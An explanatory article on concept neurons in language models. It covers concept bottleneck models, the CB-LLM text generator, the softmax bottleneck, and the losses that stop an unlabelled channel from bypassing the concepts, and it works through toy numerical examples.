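# Intrinsically interpretable neurons in generative language models, and whether they can control the text

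## What does it mean for a neuron to stand for a concept?

Concept neurons are units inside a language model that its builders train to be active when one named concept, such as "sport" or "negative review", is present in the text. The model computes its output from these units, so a person should be able to read one to see whether its concept is present, and overwrite it to change what the model writes. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) describes text generators with small sets of concepts, such as the topics of a news collection. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues at the company Guide Labs, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a model with more than 33,000 concepts. The neurons in ordinary language models have no assigned meanings, and for years researchers who looked for meanings in them found mostly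 mixtures of concepts.

### From a sentence to the next token

Given the unfinished sentence "The striker scored a late", a language model first splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Here there might be five, one per word. The model looks up a list of numbers for each token and passes these lists through a stack of layers, which mix in information from the other tokens. The layers produce a hidden state at each position, which is a list of numbers that depends on the token there and its context.

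The model stores a list of numbers for every token it could write. To predict what follows "late", it multiplies the last hidden state by each list, entry by entry, and adds up the products. The sum is that token's logit, ℓ_y = h · W_y, where h is the hidden state and W_y is the stored list for token y.

A toy version makes the arithmetic visible. Suppose the hidden state is only two numbers long, (2, 1), and the model knows only three tokens, with these invented lists:

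- "goal", (1.5, 1), which gets the logit 2 × 1.5 + 1 × 1 = 4
- "fee", (0.5, 1), which gets 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 1 = 2
- "soup", (0, 0), which gets 0

The model then turns logits into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total, which gives "goal" about 87%, "fee" about 12% and "soup" about 2%. It picks a token, adds it to the sentence and starts again. Most language models write this way, one token at a time. Steerling-8B fills in masked positions, several at once within a block, but it also ends by computing logits. Real hidden states have thousands of entries, with no labels to show which entry, if any, has to do with football.

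### Neurons and mixtures

The obvious place to look for the concept "sport" is in a neuron. A transformer, the usual architecture of language models, has a feed-forward network between the steps that move information from token to token. This network expands the list of numbers at each position, typically to four times its length, applies a simple non-linear function to each entry separately, and compresses the result again. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) defines a neuron as one entry of the expanded list, and counts it as firing when its value after the function is positive.

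There is no particular reason to expect a single entry of the hidden state to mean anything, because one could rotate the whole list and undo the rotation in the weights that read it without changing what the model computes. Inside the feed-forward network, the non-linear function acts on each entry separately, so the same rotation there would change the model. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) therefore reserves the word "neuron" for places where the architecture singles out individual entries.

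A neuron can be singled out and still be polysemantic, meaning that it fires for several unrelated things. Elhage and colleagues judged that neurons with one clear meaning were rare in large language models. Geva and colleagues had already found an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns per neuron in a small language model, a figure that the forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists with similar findings from image models. In the largest early attempt at labelling, in 2023, Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 describe every neuron in GPT-2 XL and then tested how well a language model could predict each neuron's activity from its description. Feldhus and Kopf report that only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons scored 0.8 or better on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of the low scores may be due to the describing and predicting models rather than the neurons, and Feldhus and Kopf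 note that such a score depends on a second model that is itself opaque.

The standard explanation for why training produces such mixtures is superposition, meaning that a network stores more features (properties of the input that it keeps track of) than it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues showed this in very small networks that had to represent five artificial features with two numbers. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues cautioned that it is very unclear how far this carries over to real networks.

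This packing causes interference, meaning that reading one feature also picks up a bit of the others. For example, a single number might go up with "sport" and down with "cookery". As long as football and recipes seldom appear together, a reader can take positive values as sport and negative ones as cookery and will almost always be right. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) quantify this case of two features sharing one number in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. As the features become rarer, a readout that cuts off values below zero recovers nearly all of the variation in both, while any linear readout misses at least half of the variation in each.

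Polysemantic neurons are not proof of superposition, though. Two features can be at right angles to each other, and so not overlap, yet lie diagonally to the two neurons that represent them. Each neuron then fires for both features, even though there are as many neurons as features. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by how much the features' directions overlap and how well a decoder can recover the features, not by how neurons respond.

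Researchers are reconsidering the view that ordinary neurons are hopeless to interpret. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons are as sparse a set of units as features extracted by a separate network. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found that neurons are about as clean as such features when they activate most strongly, but are still mixed over their broader range.

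### Looking for meaning afterwards, or training it in

One way to look for "sport" in a trained model is to train a probe, a small classifier that distinguishes the model's hidden states on texts about sport from its hidden states on other texts. If the probe succeeds, the hidden states contain information about sport, but even a perfect probe doesn't show that the model uses this information when it prefers "goal" to "fee". Probing is a form of post-hoc interpretation, which means explaining a model after it has been trained without any requirement that its parts be interpretable. A more ambitious post-hoc tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to split hidden states into many rarely active features. Madsen and colleagues object that two sparse autoencoders trained from different random starting points yield different sets of features, which makes it hard to say that either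 has found the model's own units.

Researchers can also change an internal value and watch the output, which partly answers the complaint about use. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) grant in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* that such interventions are more faithful to the model, at least locally. They still object that the results are too fine-grained to combine easily into an account of what the model does.

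Intrinsic interpretability builds meaningful parts into the model from the start. Gao and colleagues call a method intrinsic if its interpretable parts lie on the path of computation, so that changing them directly changes the output. Ordinary neurons also lie on that path and can be changed, so the test depends on what makes a part interpretable. Unlike an ordinary neuron, a concept neuron has a name that somebody chose before training and a training signal that trains the neuron to match that name.

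### The concept bottleneck

The design behind most of this work comes from image recognition. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, took photographs of birds from 200 species, with labels for 112 visible attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. An ordinary network goes straight from photograph to species. Theirs first computes 112 scores, one for each attribute, and then works out the species from those scores and nothing else:

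photograph → named attributes → species

The last step is a single linear layer that computes each species' score as a weighted sum of the attribute scores, the same operation that gives a token its logit. To see why the model chose a cuckoo, we can therefore rank the attributes by how much each added to the cuckoo's score.

Making such a model takes surprisingly little. Koh and colleagues resize one layer of an existing network so that it has as many neurons as there are concepts, and add a second penalty to training. In the joint version the network minimises

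error on the species + λ × error on the attributes

where λ sets how much the attributes matter. One can also train the two halves separately. The jointly trained model got 19.9% of birds wrong, against 17.5% for an ordinary network of the same kind, and the separately trained halves got about 24% wrong. In return the attributes were much easier to read. The bottleneck models misjudged about 3% of them, while linear probes on the ordinary network misjudged about 9%.

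Now suppose the photograph shows a bird with black wings and the model has given "red wing" a high score. A person who spots the mistake can overwrite the score. Koh and colleagues tested this by setting the score of a true attribute to a high value from the training data (the 95th percentile) and that of a false one to a low value (the 5th), then recomputing the species. They changed related attributes together, because a person who looks at the wing can check all the wing colours at once. Accuracy rose substantially, though usually only after several groups of attributes were corrected. The test was easier than real use would be, because the corrections came from the dataset rather than from people looking at birds, and they contained no human errors.

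Their other experiment, on the severity of arthritis in knee x-rays, gives more reason for caution, because it shows that a neuron can represent a concept accurately and still be a poor way to control the output. A small three-layer network turned ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs, into a severity grade. When Koh and colleagues trained a version that gave the concepts too little weight, replacing its concept values with the true ones made the grade slightly *worse*. Corrections also helped less when they used a linear last step instead of the small network, even though the two models were about equally accurate before any corrections. They could not explain why.

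It is also unclear what the neurons detect. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn* (2021) used post-hoc methods to trace concepts back to the input and found that they did not correspond to anything meaningful there. The bird labels show one way this could happen. Koh and colleagues gave all birds of a species the same attributes by majority vote, so a crow counts as black-winged even in a photograph that hides its wings. A neuron could therefore score well on "black wing" by recognising crows.

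### Five conditions

"Stands for a concept" thus bundles several claims that can come apart. Madsen and colleagues separate them. They treat a concept as a pair: a variable that the model computes with, and a description that a person reads. They then call a model inherently interpretable if its training procedure secures five conditions:

- Nativeness: the variable is part of the computation that produces the output.
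- Agreement: the explanation predicts what an intervention on the variable will do.
- Validity: the intervention stays within states that the model met in training.
- Interpretation: the name is right.
- Coverage: the named parts account for enough of the output.

The toy model shows how these work. Suppose we train the first of the two numbers in (2, 1) to be a concept neuron for "sport" and leave the second as an unlabelled channel, which covers whatever no named concept does. The logit of "goal" is now the sum of 3 from sport and 1 from the unlabelled channel. The sport neuron is native because its contribution is one of the numbers in that sum. We can also predict from the split that setting sport to 0 will lower the logit of "goal" by 3, and it does, from 4 to 1. The logit of "fee" drops from 2 to 1, so the two tokens become equally likely. Madsen and colleagues require the predicted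 and observed changes in a logit to differ by no more than a chosen tolerance. The difference is zero when the last step is linear.

Validity is easier to overlook. If sport ranged from 0 to 3 in training, someone could still set it to 40 and calculate the new logits exactly, but the model never learned to produce sensible text from such a state. Madsen and colleagues ask that edits stay within ranges that occurred in training or use values the model was trained to handle. The percentiles in the bird experiment roughly met this requirement.

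None of this shows that "sport" is the right name for the number. The neuron might also carry information about gender, an example of concept leakage, and every prediction about logits would still be correct. Nor does it show that the sport neuron has much effect on the output. In the toy model it supplies three quarters of the logit of "goal", but another model could produce nearly all of its logits through the unlabelled channel, and the breakdown of the rest would be correct but useless. Koh and colleagues foresaw a version of this problem. They suggested connecting the input directly to the output when the list of concepts is incomplete, but warned that one could then no longer change a concept cleanly, because the direct connection might carry the same concept.

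Guide Labs wrote these conditions to describe its own kind of model. The definition does not set a tolerance for agreement or a threshold for coverage, so two people could apply it to the same model and disagree. It is still a useful checklist, because a text generator can meet some conditions and fail others, and each failure calls for a different test. For example, checking a name requires people or a classifier to examine a set of texts, while agreement can be checked by running the model twice and subtracting one result from the other.

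Even a model that meets all five is not transparent throughout. Madsen and colleagues limit the guarantee to specified questions, such as how much each concept contributed to a given token, and state that they do not claim the entire model is understandable. In the toy model, a reader can learn that sport added 3 to the logit of "goal". If the model saw masked words in training, hiding "striker" and measuring the change in the output would show how much that word mattered. But the steps by which the layers in between turned "striker" into a sport value of 2 remain as obscure as in any other transformer.

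## Why is generating text harder than classifying it?

A text classifier reads a finished text and picks one label from a short list, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. Concept neurons suit this task well because a few hundred concepts can cover nearly everything the choice depends on. A text generator has to pick a token from a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000 for each position in the text. The choice between "the" and "a", for example, depends largely on things that nobody would think to list as concepts.

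### Early bottlenecks for text

In 2023, two groups applied the idea of the bird model to text. *Interpretable-by-Design Text Understanding with Iteratively Generated Concept Bottleneck* (Ludan, Lyu and colleagues, 2023) uses GPT-4 rather than concept neurons to measure the concepts in a text. For restaurant reviews, GPT-4 proposes a concept such as "menu variety" and a question that measures it. It then answers the question for each review, and the answer counts as +1, −1 or 0. A linear layer turns these scores into a star rating. To propose the next concept, GPT-4 receives reviews that the existing concepts fail to separate. For example, a three-star review and a five-star review may both praise the food and the atmosphere and differ only on menu variety. After 30 rounds, the model has at most 30 concepts.

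On three sentiment datasets, this method averaged 89.6% accuracy, against 90.0% for a fine-tuned GPT-3.5. It did much worse at detecting fake news, with 75.5% against GPT-3.5's 95.0%. Ludan and colleagues suggest that some judgements don't split into independent questions, since whether a claim is true may depend on when someone made it. But GPT-4's concept scores for fake news were also unreliable, with a median correlation of only 0.32 with human ratings, compared with 0.81 for restaurant reviews, so the linear layer may not be the main cause of the lower accuracy.

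In *Interpreting Pretrained Language Models via Concept Bottlenecks*, Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) added a layer to existing language models and trained one neuron in it for each concept, such as "food" or "service". A linear layer followed. Few texts came with human concept labels, so they asked ChatGPT to fill in missing labels and suggest further concepts, such as "soundtrack" for film reviews. Models without the concept layer typically classified best.

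### The five steps of CB-LLM

Asking a language model about every concept in every text gets expensive. DBpedia, a collection of encyclopedia entries in 14 categories, has 560,000 training texts, and with 476 concepts that makes 266,560,000 questions. Sun and colleagues designed the classification version of CB-LLM to avoid them. It takes five steps:

1. For each class, they give ChatGPT a few examples of typical features and ask for more. This takes one query per class and yields between 208 and 476 concepts per dataset.
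2. An embedding model turns each concept and each text into a list of numbers, so that similar meanings get similar lists. The score of concept c for text x is E(c) · E(x), the same multiply-and-add operation that produces a logit.
3. They correct the scores by setting two kinds to zero: negative scores, and scores of concepts that ChatGPT listed for a class other than the text's own.
4. They add a layer with one neuron per concept to a pretrained language model, and train both so that the neurons' values follow the pattern of the corrected scores.
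5. They set negative neuron values to zero, because a negative value for "humour" could mean either no humour or its opposite. Then they train a linear layer from concepts to classes, with a penalty that pushes most of its weights to zero.

The embedding model processes each text and each concept once, rather than every text-concept pair. Scoring the largest datasets with it took about 1.6 hours, while labelling 1,000 DBpedia texts with a language model took 8.8 hours.

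Sun and colleagues compared the result with RoBERTa, a language model designed to analyse text rather than generate it, fine-tuned in the usual way. They also built a baseline similar to the two 2023 methods, in which Llama3-8B-Instruct labelled 1,000 texts per dataset. The table gives accuracy in percent, with RoBERTa as the underlying model.

| Dataset | Classes | Concepts | CB-LLM, uncorrected | CB-LLM, corrected | Labels from Llama 3 | Ordinary RoBERTa |
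|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 (film reviews) | 2 | 208 | 90.12 | 94.07 | 92.70 | 94.62 |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 2 | 248 | 93.12 | 98.06 | 95.34 | 97.78 |
| AG News | 4 | 216 | 90.09 | 94.53 | 89.72 | 95.08 |
| DBpedia | 14 | 476 | 98.31 | 99.28 | 98.43 | 99.17 |

With the correction, CB-LLM comes within about half a point of ordinary RoBERTa on two datasets and slightly beats it on the other two. Most of this performance comes from the correction. Sun and colleagues write that CB-LLM significantly outperforms the Llama 3 baseline even without it, but with RoBERTa as the underlying model, that claim holds only on AG News, and by a small margin. With GPT-2, it holds on all four datasets.

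They also asked crowd workers to rate, from 1 to 5, how well a concept's name matched the texts that most activated its neuron. CB-LLM averaged 4.12 and the baseline 2.75, although the two tied at 3.47 on film reviews. An earlier test in *Crafting Large Language Models for Enhanced Interpretability* (Sun, Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) helps put these ratings in context because it included randomly chosen texts as a control. Those texts scored 3.08, compared with 3.92 for the texts that activated the neurons. That test covered only the ten most active neurons per dataset, so the average over all neurons could be lower.

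### What the correction puts into the neurons

The third step uses the class label, which the model is supposed to work out from the concepts. The labels come from training texts, as they do for every classifier, and the model doesn't see the label of a test text. Using them therefore isn't cheating in the usual sense, but it changes what the neurons learn.

"Overpriced" is a concept from the negative side of the Yelp list, but a customer might complain about the prices and still give a glowing review. Because that review is positive, the correction sets its target for "overpriced" to zero. The neuron therefore learns something closer to "overpriced, in a negative review". A model could also match the targets better by recognising a negative review and turning on all the negative concepts a little, whether or not the text mentions them. So the high accuracy after correction doesn't show that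 the named concepts are enough to determine the class. Some of it may come from class information that the third step added to the neurons. The bird labels had a similar problem, since they marked every crow as having black wings.

This seems to have happened in some published explanations. Sun and colleagues list the five concepts that contributed most to the model's verdict on a one-line review that praises a film as colourful, overblown and occasionally funny. These concepts include "Stunning and exotic locations" and "Stellar and diverse ensemble cast", neither of which the review mentions. For a review of a restaurant that serves sushi, the fourth concept is "Great warranty and support". But an imprecise embedding model, rather than the correction, could have caused these errors. Crowd workers also preferred explanations from models trained with the correction to those from models trained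 without it.

Sun and colleagues give the most practical demonstration, an intervention they call concept unlearning. What counts as overpriced varies between people and places, so someone might want a classifier that ignores that concept. When Sun and colleagues switched off the "overpriced" neuron, the classifier's predictions for 2,726 Yelp test reviews changed from negative to positive. One of these reviews complained about ridiculous prices but loved the lobster tails. With the neuron off, "Amazing flavors" and "Generous portion sizes" determined the prediction.

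They used a second model, which classifies whether one text implies another, to check that these were the right reviews. By its classification, 2,162 of the 2,726 reviews (79%) strongly implied overpricing. No person checked the reviews. The other 564 may be errors by the second model, or reviews in which the neuron responded to general negativity. Measuring how selective the neuron is would also require knowing how often the negative reviews that didn't change complain about prices. Still, the intervention had roughly the effect its name suggests, and anyone can read a review and see whether the new label makes sense.

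Later work on classifiers has concentrated on finding better concepts. Bhan, Choho and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Achieving Concept Completeness for Textual Concept Bottleneck Models*, add important concepts step by step, aiming for a complete set without labels from humans or a large model. *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors* describes a method that searches a potentially infinite set of concepts and beats black-box models in some settings. Zheng, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Adaptive Concept Discovery for Interpretable Few-Shot Text Classification*, classify texts using only their similarity to concepts, for tasks with few examples. Completeness is a reasonable goal for a classifier because the concepts only have to determine the class, whereas in a generator they would have to determine the probability of every possible next token.

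### Four neurons and a vocabulary

Suppose we build a news writer from the same parts. Its bottleneck has four neurons, for the four classes of AG News: world, sport, business and technology. A linear layer computes each token's logit from them:

ℓ_y = b_y + a₁W₁_y + a₂W₂_y + a₃W₃_y + a₄W₄_y

Here a₁ to a₄ are the values of the four neurons, W₁_y to W₄_y are the weights that connect them to token y, and b_y is the starting score for that token. The weights and starting scores don't change after training. All of the model's information about the text so far has to pass through the four neuron values.

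With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the model produces 100,000 logits, but they can vary in only four dimensions, one for each neuron. Turning up the sport neuron changes all the logits in a fixed pattern, perhaps raising "goal" by 1.5 and "fee" by 0.5 for each unit. Each of the other three neurons has its own pattern. Every next-token distribution the model can produce comes from the starting logits plus some mixture of these four patterns.

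If a report is about sport from beginning to end, and the neurons carry only the concepts they are named after, their values stay the same throughout the report. The logits then stay the same too, so each token's probability is the same at every position.

The toy model from before, without its unlabelled channel, illustrates this result. The sport neuron has the value 2, so "goal" gets the logit 2 × 1.5 = 3, "fee" gets 2 × 0.5 = 1 and "soup" gets 0. This makes "goal" about 84% likely, which is a good prediction after "The striker scored a late". After the model writes "goal", the text is still about sport, so the neuron stays at 2 and "goal" is again 84% likely. As a result, the model continues the prompt with "goal goal goal" three times out of five.

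Adding common words to the vocabulary wouldn't help. The model would write words like "the", "of", "match" and "goal" in the proportions typical of sports reports, but in random order. Grammar consists largely of rules about which words can follow which, and a model whose probabilities never change can't obey any of them.

The alternative is to let the neurons vary with grammar. The sport neuron might take the value 2.1 when the next word should be a noun and 1.9 when it should be a verb, with weights that turn this small difference into a large change in the logits. Training would push the neurons this way, because it rewards correct next tokens and the model has no other way to predict them. But the neuron would then encode grammar as well as sport, which is called concept leakage. A reader who saw 2.1 would think the text was slightly more about sport. Someone who fixed the neuron at 2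 to keep the text on topic would also remove the information about whether a noun or a verb should come next.

A model with four dimensions can choose among more than four tokens. Suppose there were just two neurons, and we plotted each token as a point whose coordinates are its two weights. If the points lay along an arc, some pair of neuron values could make any given token the most likely one, but its neighbours on the arc would always be the next most likely. If "soup" lay between "goal" and "winner", the model could never make both of those words likely without making "soup" likely too. A real vocabulary needs an enormous number of different combinations of likely words, because the words that make sense together differ from context to context.

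Adding more topics would not solve the problem either. With 10,000 topic neurons, the logits could vary in many more dimensions, but the probabilities would still not change if all those neurons stayed constant throughout the sports report. The model needs something that changes from one token to the next. One could add concepts such as "a noun is due" or "inside a quotation", but it would be very hard to list everything a writer takes into account. Sun and colleagues conclude that the concept layer can't capture everything needed to predict tokens, and they add an unlabelled channel next to it.

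### The softmax bottleneck

Ordinary language models face a milder version of the dimension problem. They turn logits into probabilities in a step called softmax. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2017) showed that the length of the hidden state limits which sets of probabilities a model can produce.

They imagine a huge table A with a row for every context and a column for every token. Each cell holds the logarithm of the true probability of that token in that context. The rank of the table is the number of independent patterns that one needs to build all its rows as weighted sums. A model with hidden states of length d computes its own version of the table by multiplying hidden states by the stored lists for the tokens, and the rank of that product can't exceed d. The theorem follows:

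if d < rank(A) − 1, the model gets the probabilities wrong in at least one context

This holds no matter how powerful the layers that compute the hidden states are. The "− 1" accounts for the fact that adding the same number to all logits in a row leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the model may need one fewer pattern.

Yang and colleagues wrote that hidden states at the time typically had hundreds of numbers, while vocabularies had around 100,000 tokens. They could not prove that the true table has a high rank, since nobody has access to the true probabilities of a language, but their experiments suggest that it does. With a vocabulary of 10,000 and hidden states of length 400, an ordinary model produced a table of rank 400. They then removed the limit by building a model that averages 15 separate sets of probabilities, and its table had rank 9,981. Its perplexity, which measures how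 poorly a model predicts a text, was 55.97 on held-out text, compared with 58.8 for an ordinary model of similar size. Averaging brought no improvement when they predicted single characters, which are too few for the limit to matter. This suggests that the higher rank caused the gain, rather than some side effect.

The news writer's rank is at most five, with four from the neurons and one from the starting scores. But the theorem alone doesn't show that the news writer can't write, because it guarantees an error in some context but doesn't give its size. The ordinary model with rank 400 was also only a few points worse than the one with nearly full rank. The stronger objection to the four neurons is that they can't follow grammar without leakage.

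A topic neuron can adjust word probabilities sensibly if something else supplies probabilities that already fit the grammar. Yang and colleagues give the example that "north" is likely to come before "korea" in an article on international politics, but not in a textbook on US domestic history. Suppose another part of the model gives "korea" a 5% chance based on the preceding word, and the world neuron adds 3 to its logit. This multiplies the odds by e³, or about 20, and raises the chance to about 51%. After "ate", where "korea" might have a chance of one in a million, the same addition raises it to only about 20 in a million.

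### Labels, feedback and scoring

Even with enough dimensions, a generator would be harder to train and test. A classifier makes one prediction per text and has one training label for it. A generator makes a prediction at every position, but its concept labels usually still describe whole passages. Sun and colleagues, for example, train their generator with the class labels of the same four datasets, so a sports report of 100 tokens provides 100 target tokens but only one concept label.

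A classifier can use the whole review, but a generator has only the words written so far. For example, a negative review might begin "The staff were lovely, but the steak was cold". At the word "lovely", the label is still "negative", so a neuron that tracks the sentiment so far will contradict the label, and one that matches the label must predict a complaint that hasn't appeared yet. In a generator, the same neuron that describes the text so far also has to shape what comes next.

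Its choices also feed back. Most language models compute the probability of a text as a product,

P(x₁, …, x_T) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

so that each token depends on all the tokens before it. If a classifier mislabels one review, the next review is unaffected. If a generator writes an odd word, that word becomes part of the context for everything after it, and it can shift the concept neurons too. Suppose each token had a 99% chance of being acceptable, independently of the others. Then only about 37% of 100-token texts would be free of mistakes. Real errors are not independent, and a model can recover from a strange word or be thrown off by it for several sentences.

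Feedback from earlier words can help control as well as harm it. Once a model has written "striker" and "penalty", those words make further text about football more likely, even if nobody adjusts the sport neuron again. This makes it harder to tell how much of a later sentence is due to the neuron and how much to the earlier words it helped produce.

Finally, a generation task has no single correct answer. Thousands of different sports reports would be acceptable, so one can't count correct answers as in the table above. Sun and colleagues therefore measure control and fluency separately. They measure control with a steerability score, the share of steered samples that a separate classifier assigns to the intended concept, and fluency with the samples' perplexity under another language model.

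Either score can look good even when the model is useless for its purpose. A model that writes fluent news on four equally common topics, regardless of its neurons' values, would have excellent perplexity but match the intended topic only a quarter of the time. The toy model's "goal goal goal" would probably count as sport every time. Its perplexity might not look bad either, because after enough repetitions a language model assigns a high probability to another "goal".

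## How is a text generator with concept neurons built?

The generative version of CB-LLM computes its logits from a handful of concept neurons and an unlabelled channel for everything else. Sun and colleagues build it by replacing the last step of Llama3-8B, a pretrained language model from Meta. They also tried the design on Llama2-13B and Mistral-7B.

The new last step is easy to build, but a model can learn to write well without using its concept neurons. Two of the five terms in the training loss exist to prevent this.

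### From the hidden state to the logits

At each position, the computation has four steps:

1. Llama3-8B processes the text so far and produces a hidden state.
2. The concept layer turns the hidden state into k numbers, one for each concept, and sets negative numbers to zero, an operation called ReLU.
3. The unlabelled channel turns the same hidden state into m further numbers. These have no names and can be negative.
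4. The model joins the two lists, and a linear layer computes the logit of every token in the vocabulary from the joined list.

Written out, the logit of token y is

ℓ_y = (a₁W₁_y + … + a_kW_k_y) + (r₁U₁_y + … + r_mU_m_y)

where a₁ to a_k are the values of the concept neurons, r₁ to r_m are the values of the unlabelled units, and W and U are the weights that connect them to the token.

For a toy version, take "The striker scored a late" again, with the hidden state (2, 1). There are two concept neurons, "sport" and "business", and two unlabelled units. With some invented weights, the concept layer computes

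- sport = 0.5 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 2
- business = −1 × 2 + 1 × 1 = −1, which ReLU changes to 0

and the unlabelled channel computes

- r₁ = 0 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 1
- r₂ = −0.5 × 2 + 0 × 1 = −1

The joined list is (2, 0, 1, −1). For each token, the next table shows the four numbers multiplied by their weights and the sum of the products.

| Token | From sport | From business | From r₁ | From r₂ | Logit | Probability |
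|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "goal" | 2 × 1.5 = 3 | 0 × 0 = 0 | 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 | −1 × 0.5 = −0.5 | 4 | 87% |
| "fee" | 2 × 0.5 = 1 | 0 × 1 = 0 | 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 | −1 × 0.5 = −0.5 | 2 | 12% |
| "soup" | 2 × 0 = 0 | 0 × 0 = 0 | 1 × 1 = 1 | −1 × 1 = −1 | 0 | 2% |

The sport neuron again contributes 3 to the logit of "goal", and the unlabelled channel contributes 1. To explain why the model gives one token a higher logit than another, we should compare the contributions to each token. The unlabelled channel adds 1 to both "goal" and "fee", so the whole difference of 2 between them comes from the sport neuron. Between "goal" and "soup" the difference is 4, of which 3 comes from the sport neuron and 1 from the unlabelled channel.

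To steer the model, we overwrite the concept neurons and leave the rest unchanged. If we set sport to 0 and business to 3, "goal" gets a logit of 1, "fee" gets 4 and "soup" stays at 0. "Fee" is now about 94% likely, although "The striker scored a late fee" makes little sense.

### Three losses for writing and naming

Sun and colleagues train the concept layer, the unlabelled channel and the output layer together while adapting Llama 3. They seem to have used LoRA, which freezes a model's original weights and learns a small correction to them. The evidence for this is a folder name in the trained models that the account cesun shared as *cbllm-generation*.

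The first term in the training loss is the token loss, which ordinary language models also use:

L_t = the average of −log P(x_i | x₁, …, x_{i−1})

The average runs over all texts in the dataset and all positions i in each text, x_i is the token that actually comes next, and P is the probability that the model gives it. In the toy model, if the next token is "goal", the loss at that position is −log 0.87, or about 0.14. (All logarithms here are natural ones.)

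The second is the concept loss, which gives the concept neurons their meanings:

L_c = the average of −log q_c

Here c is the text's concept label, and q_c is the probability softmax gives that label when the concept neurons' values are used as logits. With sport at 2 and business at 0, sport gets about 88%, and the loss for a sports report is about 0.13. Softmax can raise one concept's probability only by lowering others, so this loss suits labels that exclude each other. On sports reports, the loss falls as the sport neuron's value rises relative to the others, but a value of 2 doesn't necessarily mean "twice as much about sport" as a value of 1.

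The third term is a penalty on the weights from the concept neurons to the tokens:

λR(W), where R(W) = α × (sum of the absolute weights) + (1 − α) × ½ × (sum of the squared weights)

λ sets the strength of the penalty and α sets the balance between its two parts. The first part pushes many weights to exactly zero, so that each concept neuron connects to fewer tokens and people can inspect its connections more easily. In their classifiers, Sun and colleagues set α to 0.99, which makes this part dominate.

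### How the output layer can bypass the concepts

All three terms can be low even when the concept neurons have no influence on the text. Suppose training had instead given both concept neurons in the toy model an output weight of 0 for every token, and the two unlabelled units weights of (2, −2) for "goal", (1, −1) for "fee" and (0, 0) for "soup". The logits would be the same as before. "Goal" gets 1 × 2 + (−1) × (−2) = 4, "fee" gets 2 and "soup" gets 0.

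The token loss and the concept loss are therefore unchanged, since the sport neuron still has the value 2 and still detects sports reports. The penalty is lower, because the absolute weights from the concept neurons now add up to 0 instead of 3. This model therefore has a lower total loss. But if we set sport to 0 and business to 3, "goal" stays at 87%.

This failure, called bypass, can happen because both channels start from the same hidden state, so the unlabelled channel can carry any information that the concept layer extracts. Sun and colleagues warn that the output layer may rely so heavily on the unlabelled channel that the concept neurons become irrelevant. They don't discuss how their own penalty might contribute. It applies only to the weights from the concept neurons, so the same information can pass through the unlabelled channel without that penalty.

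A strict bottleneck, such as the one in the bird model, rules out bypass because the last step receives only the concepts. In *What's in the Bottle?*, a survey of more than 100 works on concept bottlenecks, Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) explain that the input must add no information about the output once the concepts are known. The four-neuron news writer could not meet this requirement without leakage. The unlabelled channel solves this problem but makes bypass possible.

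### Training the unlabelled channel against a classifier

Sun and colleagues' remedy is to remove the concept from the unlabelled channel, so that the output layer can get it only from the concept neurons. During training, they attach a linear classifier to the unlabelled channel. It takes the numbers r₁ to r_m and computes a probability p for each concept. They train it to be accurate with the detection loss,

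L_d = the average of −log p_c

where c is again the text's label. At the same time, they train the unlabelled channel to make this classifier uncertain, using the negative-entropy loss:

L_e = the average of (p₁ log p₁ + … + p_C log p_C)

C is the number of concepts. Entropy measures how evenly a set of probabilities is spread. L_e is negative entropy, so lowering it spreads the probabilities more evenly.

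Suppose there are four concepts and the classifier gives a sports report 97% for sport and 1% for each of the others. Then

L_e = 0.97 × log 0.97 + 3 × 0.01 × log 0.01 ≈ −0.03 − 0.14 = −0.17

If the classifier gives each of the four concepts a probability of 25%, the loss is 4 × 0.25 × log 0.25 ≈ −1.39, the lowest possible value with four concepts. The lowest value is −0.69 with two concepts and −2.64 with 14. Training therefore changes the unlabelled channel to move the classifier's probabilities towards an even split.

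The total loss is

L = L_c + L_t + L_e + L_d + λR(W)

L_d and L_e adjust different weights, so they don't cancel out, even though L_d rewards accurate predictions and L_e rewards uniform ones.

| Term | What lowers it | What it trains |
|---|---|---|
| L_t, token loss | A higher probability for the true next token | Language model, both channels, output layer |
| L_c, concept loss | A higher value for the neuron that matches the label | Language model, concept layer |
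| λR(W), weight penalty | Smaller and fewer weights from concepts to tokens | Output weights of the concept neurons |
| L_d, detection loss | Accurate concept predictions from the unlabelled channel | Linear classifier only |
| L_e, negative entropy | More uniform predictions by that classifier | Unlabelled channel and language model |

In the toy model with bypass, the classifier would soon learn that a strongly negative r₂ goes with sport. The negative-entropy loss would then push r₂ towards similar values for sports and business texts. If another combination of units still carried information about sport, the classifier could learn to use it, and the loss would push that information out too. Ideally, this continues until no linear combination of the unlabelled units helps to predict the concept. Sun and colleagues discard the classifier after training, so it plays no part in generating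 text.

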